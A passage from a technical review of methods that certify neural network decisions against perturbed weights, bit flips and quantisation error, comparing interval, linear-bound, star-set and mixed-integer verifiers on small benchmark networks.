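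Interval arithmetic takes little computation. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that multiplying two interval matrices takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary matrix multiplication. But interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent, which can loosen its bounds. In the cancellation example, one weight feeds two equal neurons, and the margin is 1 plus the difference of their outputs. Interval arithmetic gives both outputs the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so its lower limit for the margin is 1 − 2ε, as if one output could fall while the other rose. This limit is no better than the one obtained from norms.

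Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, recovers part of the loss using derivatives. His method, mixed monotonicity, bounds the derivative of each output with respect to every uncertain weight, bias and input. If a derivative never changes sign, the output is smallest at one end of that weight's interval and largest at the other, so evaluating the network at the right ends gives exact limits. If the sign may change, the method adds an error term to keep the limits sound. It does this for every run of consecutive layers that ends at the current one and keeps the tightest limits. In the cancellation example, the derivatives along the two branches are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the computed margin is exactly 1 as long as the weight stays positive.

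Meyer tested the method on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, drawing random limits between −1 and 1 for every weight, bias and input. The width of the computed output set was 21 for one layer, 201 for two, 2,144 for three and 2.9 million for six, or roughly ten times more for each extra layer. Some of this growth is real, because if the limits are uniform draws, setting every weight to its upper limit multiplies the outputs by about seven per layer. The noise in this test is also about as large as the weights, far more than rounding would cause, so the growth rate does not carry over to hardware.

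He also extended a symbolic method, which represents each neuron by a formula in the uncertain quantities. The formula is linear in the input when the weights are exact, but uncertain weights introduce products of weights from different layers, and the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. At two layers, the symbolic method took 368 seconds, compared with 0.25 for mixed monotonicity, and its output set was wider (263 against 201). It ran out of memory at three layers, while mixed monotonicity handled ten layers of 100 neurons in 47 minutes, using less than a gigabyte. Any practical method that tracks dependence therefore has to simplify the products of weights.

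Interval weights are also used for purposes other than modelling noise. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) merges neurons to make a network smaller and uses interval weights to cover the differences between the merged neurons. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) generalises the idea from intervals to other kinds of sets and leaves its use for uncertain weights to future work.

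### A pair of lines around each ReLU

Weng and colleagues bound each logit by linear functions of the noisy weights. Suppose that only layer N is noisy. Its input z is then known exactly, so the value y that enters each ReLU of that layer lies within ε‖z‖₁ of its unperturbed value. Call the ends of this range l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes y on unchanged, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. Otherwise the ReLU bends somewhere inside the range, and two parallel lines enclose it:

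u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For a range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1).

To bound a logit from above, one starts from its formula as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Each output with a positive weight is replaced by its upper line, and each output with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the outputs one layer further back. One collects the terms and repeats the step until only layer N remains. The bound is then linear in the noisy weights, and its largest value over the box is

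ΛWz + ε‖Λ‖₁‖z‖₁ + constant,

where W is the unperturbed weight matrix of layer N, Λ is a row of coefficients with one entry per neuron of that layer, and the constant collects the biases and the offsets of the lines. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged. The lines in later layers also need a range for every neuron, so the method first runs the same procedure for each hidden layer in turn, as if it were the output.

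Collecting terms restores the cancellation. In the example with two equal neurons, the weight affects the margin with a coefficient of 1 along one branch and −1 along the other. These coefficients sum to zero before the absolute value is taken, so the bound on the margin is exactly 1. In the ten-layer network where every neuron computes h + h − h, the error stays at ε as long as the neurons remain active, while the norm and interval bounds are both 59,049ε.

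Each neuron's range and the lines both depend on ε, so no formula gives the certified radius directly. Weng and colleagues find it by bisection. They choose an ε, check whether the lower bound of the correct logit exceeds the upper bound of every other logit, and then try a larger or smaller value. Each successful check is a proof, so stopping the search early can make the radius smaller but not invalid.

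This check is looser than it needs to be because it bounds the two logits separately. If the two equal neurons feed different logits, the method pairs the lowest value of one logit with the highest value of the other, which loses the cancellation again. Subtracting the rival's last-layer weights from those of the correct class, then bounding the margin as a single output, avoids this.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) works through a small ReLU network with two hidden layers and two inputs, which range from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 3. These inputs can also be read as two noisy weights, each multiplying a fixed input of 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between −56 and 32. Substituting linear bounds backwards from the output narrows this to between −42 and 24.3. The true range is −33 to 18.9, so the linear bounds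 remove about 60% of the excess width in this example.

Bounds computed layer by layer don't always help. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 3, Weng and colleagues' linear lower bound on the ReLU allows an output of −0.75. Interval arithmetic would exclude this value, since a ReLU's output is never negative. Such errors build up with depth. In Weng and colleagues' ten-layer networks, trained on four image datasets, the certified radius shrank by a factor of between 11 and 44 for each additional layer between the noise and the output.

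When two layers are noisy, Weng and colleagues use the linear bounds only up to the input of the second. They apply interval arithmetic with the simpler product rule to that layer and continue with intervals to the output. The switch discards all information about how neurons vary together, even though most of the noise may still have to pass through several layers.

### Weights as uncertain inputs

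Xu and colleagues avoid the switch. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, represents a network as a graph of operations and derives linear bounds for the whole graph automatically, much as standard software derives gradients. Weights enter the graph in the same way as inputs, so either can be uncertain. The only new ingredient is a linear bound on the product of an uncertain weight w′ and an uncertain value z. If w′ is at least a and z is at least l, then (w′ − a)(z − l) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

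w′z ≥ az + lw′ − al.

The right-hand side is linear in both unknowns, so the backward substitution can continue through the noisy layer. Similar inequalities bound the product from above. In the two-weight network, the lower bound equals (1 − ε)² at the worst corner, which again gives the true tolerance of 0.5.

The direction in which bounds are calculated matters more for noisy weights than for noisy inputs. Working backwards from the output takes computation proportional to the number of outputs, usually one per class. A forward calculation has to track a coefficient for every uncertain quantity at every neuron, which is infeasible with millions of noisy weights. Xu and colleagues found that the most efficient combination was interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons' ranges and a backward pass for the output alone.

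Their only experiment with perturbed weights bounds the training loss instead of decisions. They trained networks with three layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons on small parts of MNIST. The weights of all three layers could change at once, each layer's by a Euclidean distance of up to 1% of its norm. For ordinarily trained networks, the certified increase in the loss was between 2.8 and 4.8. Training against the bound reduced this increase to between 0.95 and 1.8. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct decision, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. Average increases of about 1 or more are therefore too large to guarantee that a typical decision survives.

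Later researchers developed linear bounds for uncertain weights mainly to study training data. Sosnin and colleagues compute a box that contains every set of weights that training could produce if an attacker altered some of the examples. They then check whether all networks in the box make the same prediction, which is the same problem as certifying a decision against weight noise. For this check, they extend CROWN, a widely used method for computing linear bounds under input noise, to weights that lie in intervals. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the same extension for certificates about unlearning and privacy, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses boxes of reachable weights to bound the loss on individual examples.

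Sosnin and colleagues found that their version of CROWN is not always tighter than interval arithmetic when the weights are uncertain, because the two methods multiply in different orders. For example, an uncertain weight between −1 and 1 might multiply the sum of two known values, 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic works forwards, so it adds the values first and gets a product of zero. CROWN works backwards, so it multiplies the weight by each value separately and gets two intervals from −1 to 1, whose sum runs from −2 to 2. If the uncertainty comes first and the cancelling weights come later, the backward order gives the tighter bound. In their experiments, CROWN was tighter for deeper networks and interval arithmetic for some shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter limit for each quantity.

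### Star sets

ModelStar, the method of Zubair and colleagues, describes the possible values of a whole layer with a star set. This is a centre c plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where the numbers α₁ to αₘ may vary within linear constraints. Each pair of a number and its vector is called a generator.

In the first noisy layer, each perturbed weight gets its own generator. αⱼ is the change in that weight, and vⱼ is the effect of a unit change on the layer's outputs. For example, if the weight connects an input with value 3 to the first of two neurons, vⱼ is (3, 0). Because the layer's input is fixed, its output depends linearly on the weight changes, and the star set contains exactly the outputs that permitted perturbations can produce (Zubair and colleagues, Theorem 4.1).

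The next linear layer multiplies the centre and every vector by its weight matrix. The same αⱼ then appears in the value of every neuron that the perturbed weight can influence, and opposing effects cancel in the multiplication. In the example with two equal neurons, the vector is (1, 1) after the copy and zero after the subtraction.

A generator can also describe several weights that change together. If a drop in voltage scaled a whole layer by an unknown factor between 0.98 and 1.02, a single generator with vector Wz would cover it. A box around the weights would also contain the scaled layers, but it would include many perturbations that such a fault never causes.

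The star set needs one generator per weight, which soon becomes too many. The first layer of the MNIST network in the tests below has 802,816 weights and 1,024 neurons. Theorem 4.2 replaces the star set with a box around it, which needs only one generator per neuron. The limits for a neuron come from adding up the largest effect each weight change can have on it.

For a fully connected layer with independent noise, this reduction to a box loses nothing. Each weight feeds a single neuron, so the neurons' errors are independent and the set is already a box. In a convolutional layer, the same weight acts at many positions of the image. If one weight raises two outputs by the same amount, the star set is a diagonal line, and the box around it is a square that includes points where one output rises and the other falls. If a later layer subtracts one output from the other, the errors cancel at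 every point on the line but not at every point in the square.

ReLUs loosen the bounds further. When a neuron's input y can be negative or positive, Zubair and colleagues' approximate mode adds a variable for the neuron's output and constrains it to be at least 0, at least y, and at most the upper line that Weng and colleagues use. These constraints form a triangle with half the area of the region between Weng and colleagues' parallel lines. However, finding a neuron's range can require solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a wide layer has thousands of neurons. At the output, one more linear program for each rival class tests whether any point in the set gives the rival a logit at least as high as the correct class's. This test uses both logits at the same point, so it avoids the looseness that comes from bounding them separately.

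If a second layer is also noisy, the changes αⱼ in the first layer multiply the changes βₖ in the second. A star set cannot represent these products. Theorem 4.3 keeps all terms with a single α or β unchanged, treats each product αⱼβₖ as a new independent variable, and puts a box around the combined effect of the products. If the incoming set has m generators and the layer has n neurons and q perturbations, the result has at most m + n + q generators.

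The set is no longer exact, but the error comes only from the products of changes. When the changes are small, these products are much smaller, so most of the information about dependence is kept through the second noisy layer. Weng and colleagues switch to intervals, which also discards the dependence in the larger terms.

### The methods on two small networks

The table gives the certified radius of each method on the two small networks. The duplicated neuron is the cancellation example, in which one logit is the whole margin and the rival logit is fixed at zero.

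| Method | Two weights in series (true tolerance 0.5) | Duplicated neuron (true tolerance unlimited) |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sum formula | 0.323 | 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic, four products | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed monotonicity, Meyer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parallel lines, Weng and colleagues | 0.323 | 2.41 |
| auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues | 0.5 | 2 |
| ModelStar, Zubair and colleagues | 0.323 | 2.41 |

In the last column, the row-sum formula and interval arithmetic stop at 0.5 because they treat the two equal outputs as independent from the start. The other four methods keep the cancellation until ε exceeds 1. Beyond that, the weight can become negative and the inputs to both ReLUs may cross zero, so these methods allow the two outputs to differ even though they are still equal.

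ModelStar does worse than plain interval arithmetic on the two weights in series. When both weights fall by ε, the product of their changes is +ε², but ModelStar allows it to be as low as −ε². The inequality in auto_LiRPA does not allow this. No method in the table is best on both networks, but all are sound, so one can run several and keep the largest radius.

### Tests on trained networks

Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar with the methods of Weng and colleagues and of Tsai and colleagues. Their main test network has six fully connected layers and classifies MNIST digits with 99.72% accuracy. They took 200 correctly classified images, 20 of each digit, and let every weight in one layer move independently by up to a given percentage of the range of that layer's weights.

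With noise of 0.03% in the first layer, ModelStar certified 189 of the 200 images, while Weng and colleagues' method certified 52. All three methods gave similar results for noise in the last layer, as expected, because no ReLU follows it and the simple formula is exact. The fourth and fifth layers have 65,536 weights each, but at the same noise level ModelStar certified fewer images when the noise was in the fourth. Zubair and colleagues attribute this to the extra ReLU layer that the error must pass through, although the true tolerance of the two layers may also differ.

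The gap widened when two layers were noisy. With noise in the third and fourth layers, ModelStar certified all 200 images in some settings where Weng and colleagues' method certified none. This fits the difference in how the two methods treat a second noisy layer. Zubair and colleagues left Tsai and colleagues' method out of this test, saying it gives no bound for noise in several layers, although Tsai and colleagues' paper contains a formula for noise in all layers.

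For these comparisons, Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version of the older method from the description in the paper, because they did not find the code in the repository that Weng and colleagues had published. The misprinted sign is unlikely to explain the result of 200 against 0, because a lower limit that is too high makes the intervals too narrow, which would have increased the number of images that the older method appeared to certify. Bounding the logits separately could explain part of its poor result, and a version that bounds the margin directly might do better.

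Zubair and colleagues also tested VGG19, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights but only 4,096 neurons, so the reduction to one generator per neuron makes the calculation possible. At 0.01% noise in that layer, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images, and Weng and colleagues' method certified 8. With so few images, each share is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. ModelStar took about twice as long in some cases, and its running time rose steeply with the noise, reaching an average of 120 minutes per image at 1%. Zubair and colleagues did not test noise in the earlier convolutional layers because it would have required too much time and memory.

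They did test convolutional layers in a smaller network for MNIST, using 20 images. All 20 were certifiable up to noise of about 0.5% of the weight range in the first convolutional layer and 0.2% in the second, but only about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03% in the third, fourth and fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute the sudden drop mainly to the box reduction, which they used only from the third layer on, where the weights outnumber the neurons. But the number of noisy weights also rises from 72 in the first layer to 73,728 in the fifth, and more noisy weights can do more damage. Running the second layer both with and without the reduction would separate the two effects.

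In the second convolutional layer, keeping one generator for each of the 1,152 weights avoided the box but made certification slower than in the first layer, which has only 72 weights. This happened even though the error passed through fewer ReLU layers. A ModelStar user can therefore get tighter bounds by using more computing time, as long as the generators fit in memory.

Zubair and colleagues also tested ModelStar on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons. ModelStar generally certified larger perturbations than Weng and colleagues' method, but again needed more computation. The safety rules for these networks cover whole ranges of inputs, such as distances and headings, but Zubair and colleagues checked each rule only at the midpoint of its range. With a range of inputs, the first noisy layer would multiply uncertain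 inputs by uncertain weights, so ModelStar's set would no longer be exact at that layer.

ModelStar has a large lead over the 2020 and 2021 methods, but Zubair and colleagues did not compare it with auto_LiRPA, mixed monotonicity or the extended version of CROWN. All three can handle noise in several layers, and auto_LiRPA and CROWN also keep linear information about dependence beyond the second noisy layer, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from star sets and how much from the weakness of the older methods.

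## Can it be proved that no bit flip changes the decision?

The bounds so far cover small changes to many weights, but a bit flip makes a large change to one. Flipping the sign bit of a weight stored as a signed integer changes the weight by half the range it can represent. That is more than a thousand times the 0.03% noise in the ModelStar tests, so a box that let every weight move that far would be useless.

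A better perturbation set allows a large change to one weight and no change to the others. In the earlier last-layer example, the margin was 5, the features summed to 50, and every weight could move by 0.05. If the weights span a range of 1, flipping a weight's sign bit moves it by 0.5, ten times the certified radius. But the margin then falls by at most 0.5 times the feature which that weight multiplies, so the decision stays the same if every feature is below 10. Flips in earlier layers are harder to bound, because such a large change can switch many later neurons on or off.

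### Flipped exponents

Floating-point weights are worse. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 mantissa bits that set its digits. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0, changes the stored exponent by 2^j, which multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). For the top exponent bit (j = 7), the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, flipping this bit turns a weight of 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴.

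*RangeGuard* (2026) analyses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same exponent field as float32, and finds that an exponent flip enlarges the number if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and shrinks it if the bit goes from 1 to 0. The weight 0.078125 has exponent bits 01111011, so only two of the eight exponent flips enlarge it, one by a factor of 2¹²⁸ and the other by 16. The other six shrink it, which at worst has the effect of setting it to zero. A sign flip changes a number by twice its magnitude, and a mantissa flip changes it by at most half its magnitude.

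The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and flipping any one of the other 31 bits leaves such a weight below 2. A verifier could therefore cover those 31 flips with a bounded interval, though a wide one for a typical small weight. The main obstacle is the top bit. If it flips in a positive weight with a positive input, the neuron's output outweighs everything else in the network, which then usually picks the class whose score that neuron raises most, whatever the image shows. The same flip turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN, the code for an undefined number.

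*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) measured such damage by aiming electromagnetic pulses at embedded hardware. A single pulse widened the range of 32-bit floating-point weights by a factor of about 10³⁹ and turned more than 1% of the weights in each block into NaN. Weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers cannot grow like this, because the quantisation scale limits their size. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can almost always compromise a floating-point network, so looking for damaging flips is more useful than trying to prove there are none. Their method could accept floating-point weights with different intervals, but they have not tested this.

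### Testing every flip on one input

For a single fixed input, the question can be settled without bounds by flipping each stored bit in turn, running the network and checking the decision. If the decision never changes, this proves that no single-bit flip can change it for that input. Otherwise, the test finds every single-bit flip that does. The method also works for 32-bit floating-point weights, with 32 runs per weight. If run on the actual device, the test also accounts for rounding in the arithmetic, provided that the device computes the same way each time.

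One example is a 4-bit network from Zhang and colleagues, which has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes, and all its biases are zero.

| Neuron | Stored integers | Quantisation step | Weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | −7, −3 | 0.1 | −0.7, −0.3 |
| Second hidden neuron | 3, 7 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| First logit | −7, 0 | 1/7 | −1, 0 |
| Second logit | 6, −1 | 1/7 | 0.857, −0.143 |

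For the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron receives −1 and outputs 0, and the second outputs 1. The logits are 0 and −0.143, so the first class wins by 0.143. The last weight in the table is stored as the integer −1, or 1111 in binary. Flipping its sign bit gives 0111, which is 7, so the weight becomes 1. The second logit then rises to 1, so the second class wins. Flipping any of the other three bits turns the stored −1 into −5, −3 or −2, which lowers the second logit and widens the first class's lead.

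Only one other flip among the 32 bits of the eight weights changes the decision. Flipping the sign bit of the weight between the second hidden neuron and the first logit changes it from 0 to −8, which lowers the first logit to −1.143. The four biases add 16 possible flips. Three of these change the class, and a fourth produces a tie.

This test takes little computation for small networks. The largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full has 129,900 parameters (weights and biases), so at 8 bits there are about a million single flips. Running the network once for each flip takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds. The computing time rises quickly for larger networks and many test images. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that a conventional campaign of 753,050 weight faults on ResNet8, a small image classifier, took 14 hours and 34 minutes. At that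 rate, testing every bit of a million 8-bit weights would take about six and a half days.

*TreeFI*'s own method for choosing faults needed only 79,426 of them, and an hour and a half, to estimate nearly the same failure rates. But sampling cannot show that the untested flips are harmless. In the 4-bit example, ten weight flips chosen at random would miss both damaging ones 47% of the time.

Exhaustive testing also covers only the exact input tested. If the pixels may vary slightly, there are too many images to try, so a proof needs bounds again.

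### How BFAVerifier covers a region of inputs

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier to decide whether every input in a region keeps its class under every permitted attack. They describe an attacker with two numbers, m and n. The attacker may change up to m parameters and flip up to n bits in each. With K parameters of Q bits, the number of ways to attack exactly m parameters is

C(K, m) · ( C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n) )^m,

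where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single 8-bit parameter can take 8 new values if the attacker may flip one bit, 36 for up to two bits and 162 for up to four. BFAVerifier deals with m = 1, so only one parameter is wrong at a time.

The obvious method is to build each flipped network and bound its logits over the input region with DeepPoly, an established verifier for input noise. This takes one run per flip. BFAVerifier avoids most of these runs by replacing the attacked parameter with a variable that ranges over an interval containing all its possible flipped values.

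The 8-bit weight of 85 from the first section can take eight values after one flip, ranging from −43 to 117. A single interval covering them all would also include many values that no flip can produce, so BFAVerifier analyses the positive and negative values separately, here as the interval from 21 to 117 and the single value −43. If the bounds are too loose to prove an interval safe, it splits the interval at the midpoint and shrinks each part to the values that flips can reach, here 21 to 69 and 81 to 117. It repeats this binary search until it has proved every part safe or is left with a single value that it cannot prove safe. Analysing a single value is essentially the same as checking that flip on its own.

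The bounds themselves come from SymPoly, an extension of DeepPoly to unknown parameters. DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between a lower line L(x) and an upper line U(x), where x is the neuron's input. When x can have either sign, the upper line is the one that Weng and colleagues use. The lower line is either 0 or x itself, whichever leaves the smaller area. SymPoly then has to bound the product of the ReLU's output and a weight between a and b:

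| Weight interval | Lower bound on the product | Upper bound on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | a · L(x) | b · U(x) |
| Never positive | a · U(x) | b · L(x) |
| Either sign | a · U(x) | b · U(x) |

These bounds rely on the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. Multiplying the weight interval by everything between the two lines would be sound but looser, because the lower line can fall below zero. For example, if x runs from −1 to 3, the lower line is x. With a weight between 0.5 and 1, the simple multiplication gives a lower bound of −1 on the product and SymPoly gives −0.5, while the true product is never below 0.

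SymPoly treats the rest of the network as DeepPoly does, substituting linear bounds backwards until they depend only on the input. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is sound.

In the 4-bit example, the last weight is stored as −1 and can become −5, −3, −2 or 7. BFAVerifier analyses the interval from −5 to −1 and the single value 7. Over the interval, the second logit is at most −1/7 for the input (1, 1), so the decision is safe. At 7, the second logit is 1, so the proof fails and BFAVerifier adds the weight to a list of suspects.

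### An exact answer for the suspects

A failed proof may only mean that the bounds were loose. BFAVerifier therefore writes the question for all the suspects as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear constraints with on/off variables. If parameter w can become w¹, w² and so on, its value in the program is

w + (w¹ − w)δ¹ + (w² − w)δ² + …,

where each δ is 0 or 1. Exactly one δ among all the suspects must equal 1, so the solver has to choose one parameter and one flipped value. Other on/off variables record which ReLUs are active, and a final constraint requires another class to win. Any solution is a specific flip and a specific input that together change the decision. If there is no solution, the network is safe for the whole region.

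The program has to multiply the chosen weight by a neuron value z that varies with the input. This would normally produce a product of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot represent. But δ can only be 0 or 1, so if z lies between 0 and u, a new variable p equals δz exactly when

0 ≤ p ≤ uδ and z − u(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ z.

Wurm shows that if many weights can vary continuously within intervals, verifying that the decision stays the same has no mixed-integer encoding of manageable size in general, unless two complexity classes that most researchers expect to differ are the same. Whether the problem is equally hard when only one weight varies continuously is an open question. For bit flips, Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a combination of flip and input that changes the decision is NP-complete, as is finding a damaging input perturbation when the weights are fixed.

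BFAVerifier is therefore complete in principle, but in practice the solver often runs out of time. The solver also works with small numerical tolerances, so an answer that depends on a near-tie is less certain than it would be in theory.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues first compared their bounds with checking each flip separately. They used 28 MNIST networks with between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. At 8 bits, the bounds cut the total time from 488 GPU hours to about 15. At 4 bits, where each parameter has fewer possible flips, they cut it from 73 hours to 14. BFAVerifier proved every parameter safe that the slower method did, and occasionally a few more. Without the binary search, it would have missed up to 0.59% of the parameters.

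This comparison sampled at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. In the largest network, that is 1,110 of about 6 million parameters, so the test does not show whether that network as a whole is safe. The largest network checked in full has 500 hidden neurons.

Detailed results are reported for six small 8-bit networks, with one bit flip and fixed inputs. Each network was tested on 20 images, with every parameter treated as open to attack.

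| Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Share of parameters proved safe by the bounds | Images proved safe | Images with a damaging flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 99.7% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 99.9% | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 99.9% | 0 | 20 |

The bounds proved over 99% of the parameters safe in every network, yet 69 of the 120 decisions can be changed by a single flip. Both results hold because one weak parameter is enough to lose the certificate. In the smallest network, the unproved 0.3% is about 25 parameters. The percentages are also too coarse to show which networks have safe decisions. The 3 × 50 and 5 × 50 networks both show 99.9%, but every decision of the first is safe and every decision of the second can be changed. Zhang and colleagues do not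 explain why the 5 × 50 network does so much worse than the 5 × 30 one.

They also write that BFAVerifier verified the absence of bit-flip attacks in all 2,160 tasks on the small networks. Those tasks include the 69 failures above, so this can only mean that the tool reached an answer every time, not that every answer was "safe".

They then tested two larger networks, with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Every pixel could vary by up to a given radius, presumably in grey levels out of 255. The table combines results for both networks, both bit widths and attacks of up to one, two and four flips in the same parameter.

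| Input radius | Proved safe | Damaging flip found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

At radius 0, exhaustive testing would have given the same answers, probably much faster, since BFAVerifier's bounds alone took about 12 minutes per task. BFAVerifier is useful at radii 2 and 4, where exhaustive testing is impossible. More than a third of the tasks at radius 4 timed out, although BFAVerifier solved some of them when allowed up to four hours, mostly by proving safety.

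It is still unclear whether using fewer bits makes a network more robust to flips. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these networks that it does, having found 7 damaging cases at 4 bits and 13 at 8 bits. But in their larger comparison, with one flip and fixed inputs, the bounds failed for a slightly larger share of the sampled parameters at 4 bits (1.45%) than at 8 bits (0.97%).

### Tests on aircraft collision avoidance

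The results for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are much less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions because DeepPoly could prove few of the safety rules for the original networks. They selected 55 combinations of network and rule that hold when no bit is flipped, then allowed up to one, two or four flips in one 8-bit parameter. Of the 165 resulting tasks, BFAVerifier proved 14 safe, found damaging flips in 133 and timed out on 18.

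The outcome depended strongly on the rule. The rule that the network should advise no conflict for a distant aircraft accounts for 13 of the 14 proofs and 16 of the 18 timeouts. The other rules cover an aircraft that is straight ahead or close by, where wrong advice is most dangerous. For these rules, a single corrupted parameter could produce the wrong advice in 120 of 123 tasks, though each rule covers a range of inputs and the error may occur in only a small part of it.

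A failed certificate can still be useful because BFAVerifier lists the parameters it could not prove safe. These were concentrated in the earlier layers of the ACAS Xu networks and the middle layers of the small MNIST networks. If error-correcting memory protects every listed parameter, no single-parameter attack on the rest can change the decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could mean protecting as little as 0.01% of a network. But the list depends on the input region, so a system that must handle many input regions needs to protect every parameter listed for any of them.

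### More than one corrupted parameter

Zhang and colleagues justify the limit of one parameter by saying that flipping several chosen bits through Rowhammer is slow and unlikely to succeed. But they cite DeepHammer, an attack whose paper's title describes a "targeted chain of bit flips". *The Weight of a Bit* also found that electromagnetic pulses corrupt many weights at once. A proof for one parameter does not extend to such cases, because the effects of individually harmless flips can add up. For example, if the margin is 1 and two flips each reduce it by 0.6, either flip alone leaves the decision unchanged, but both together change it.

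The number of cases to test grows quickly with the number of simultaneous bit flips. A million 8-bit weights have 8 million single flips, 3.2 × 10¹³ pairs and 8.5 × 10¹⁹ triples. At a microsecond per run, testing every case on one input would take 8 seconds for single flips, a year for pairs and nearly three million years for triples. Computing BFAVerifier's bounds took about 17 milliseconds per parameter on the two larger networks when the pixels could vary. The bigger of the two has 129,900 parameters, which form 8.4 billion pairs. At 17 milliseconds per pair, checking them all would take over four years for one input region.

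SymPoly can handle several unknown parameters together, so the difficulty is grouping the pairs to need far fewer runs without making the bounds too loose. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work. The exact program could allow two flips by changing one constraint, but it could no longer leave out parameters that are safe on their own, since they might do damage in combination, so it would need on/off variables for every bit in the network.

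The last layer is an exception because, for a fixed input, each flip there changes the gap between two logits by a fixed amount, and these amounts add up. For each rival class, one can find the worst attack on m parameters by calculating the most damaging flip for each parameter and adding up the m largest changes. This gives an exact answer without trying combinations of flips, but only if all the flips are in that layer.

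No verifier published by late 2026 appears to cover several corrupted parameters or floating-point weights in networks of useful size. Other kinds of network are also largely untested. BFAVerifier can in principle handle convolutional layers, where one stored weight acts at many positions, but Zhang and colleagues expect looser bounds and report no experiments. For smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, they use only the bounds, so BFAVerifier is no longer complete. It proved 347 of 360 tasks for a sigmoid network and 311 of 360 for a tanh network, and left the rest undecided.

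Faults can also occur outside the weights and biases. Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, study single-bit flips in other parts of a quantised network's implementation. BFAVerifier assumes, for example, that the quantisation step is correct. If the hardware stores the step in floating point, flipping one of its exponent bits rescales every weight and bias in the layer.

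## What can be proved about quantised, pruned and low-rank versions of a network?

If the input is known and the network has already been compressed, running both versions shows whether they make the same decision. A proof is therefore worthwhile only for whole regions of inputs, for inputs that haven't arrived yet, or for a compression that the engineer hasn't chosen yet. Once the compression is chosen, the error in every weight is known, so a verifier doesn't have to cover a whole box of possible weights.

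### Tracking the difference between two networks

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds how far a quantised network's output can lie from the original's, for every input in a region. It covers networks with rounded activations as well as rounded weights. In a small example from the paper, rounding the weights alone shifts the output by up to 0.044, and rounding the activations too raises this to 0.067.

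Bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting gives a loose bound on their difference, because it lets the two networks receive different inputs. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 in the original network and 0.98 in the quantised one, and its input lies between 0 and 10. The separate output ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.8, so subtracting them allows a difference (quantised minus original) anywhere from −10 to 9.8. When both networks receive the same input x, the difference is −0.02x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.

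QEBVerif therefore carries the difference itself from layer to layer. Let x be a value entering a neuron in the original network and x + δ the corresponding value in the quantised one, and let w and w̃ be the original and rounded weights. Then

w̃(x + δ) − wx = w̃δ + (w̃ − w)x.

The term w̃δ is the error carried over from earlier layers, and (w̃ − w)x is the new error from rounding this weight. QEBVerif adds these terms over all the neuron's inputs, then adds the rounding error of the bias and up to half a step for rounding the result. The activation needs many separate cases because the quantised network sets negative values to zero and also caps large ones at the top of its grid. A more precise version of the method replaces the intervals with linear functions of the network's input, much as Weng and colleagues' backward substitution does.

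Zhang, Song and Sun took 30 MNIST images, let every pixel vary by up to three grey levels, and tested whether the error stayed below each of five bounds (1, 2, 4, 6 and 8), which makes 150 tasks per network. The table gives the average width of the computed error interval at 8 bits and, in brackets, the number of tasks proved.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Separate bounds | Joint tracking, intervals | Joint tracking, linear formulas |
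|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 79,500 | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 24.6 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 55.4 (0) | 40.8 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
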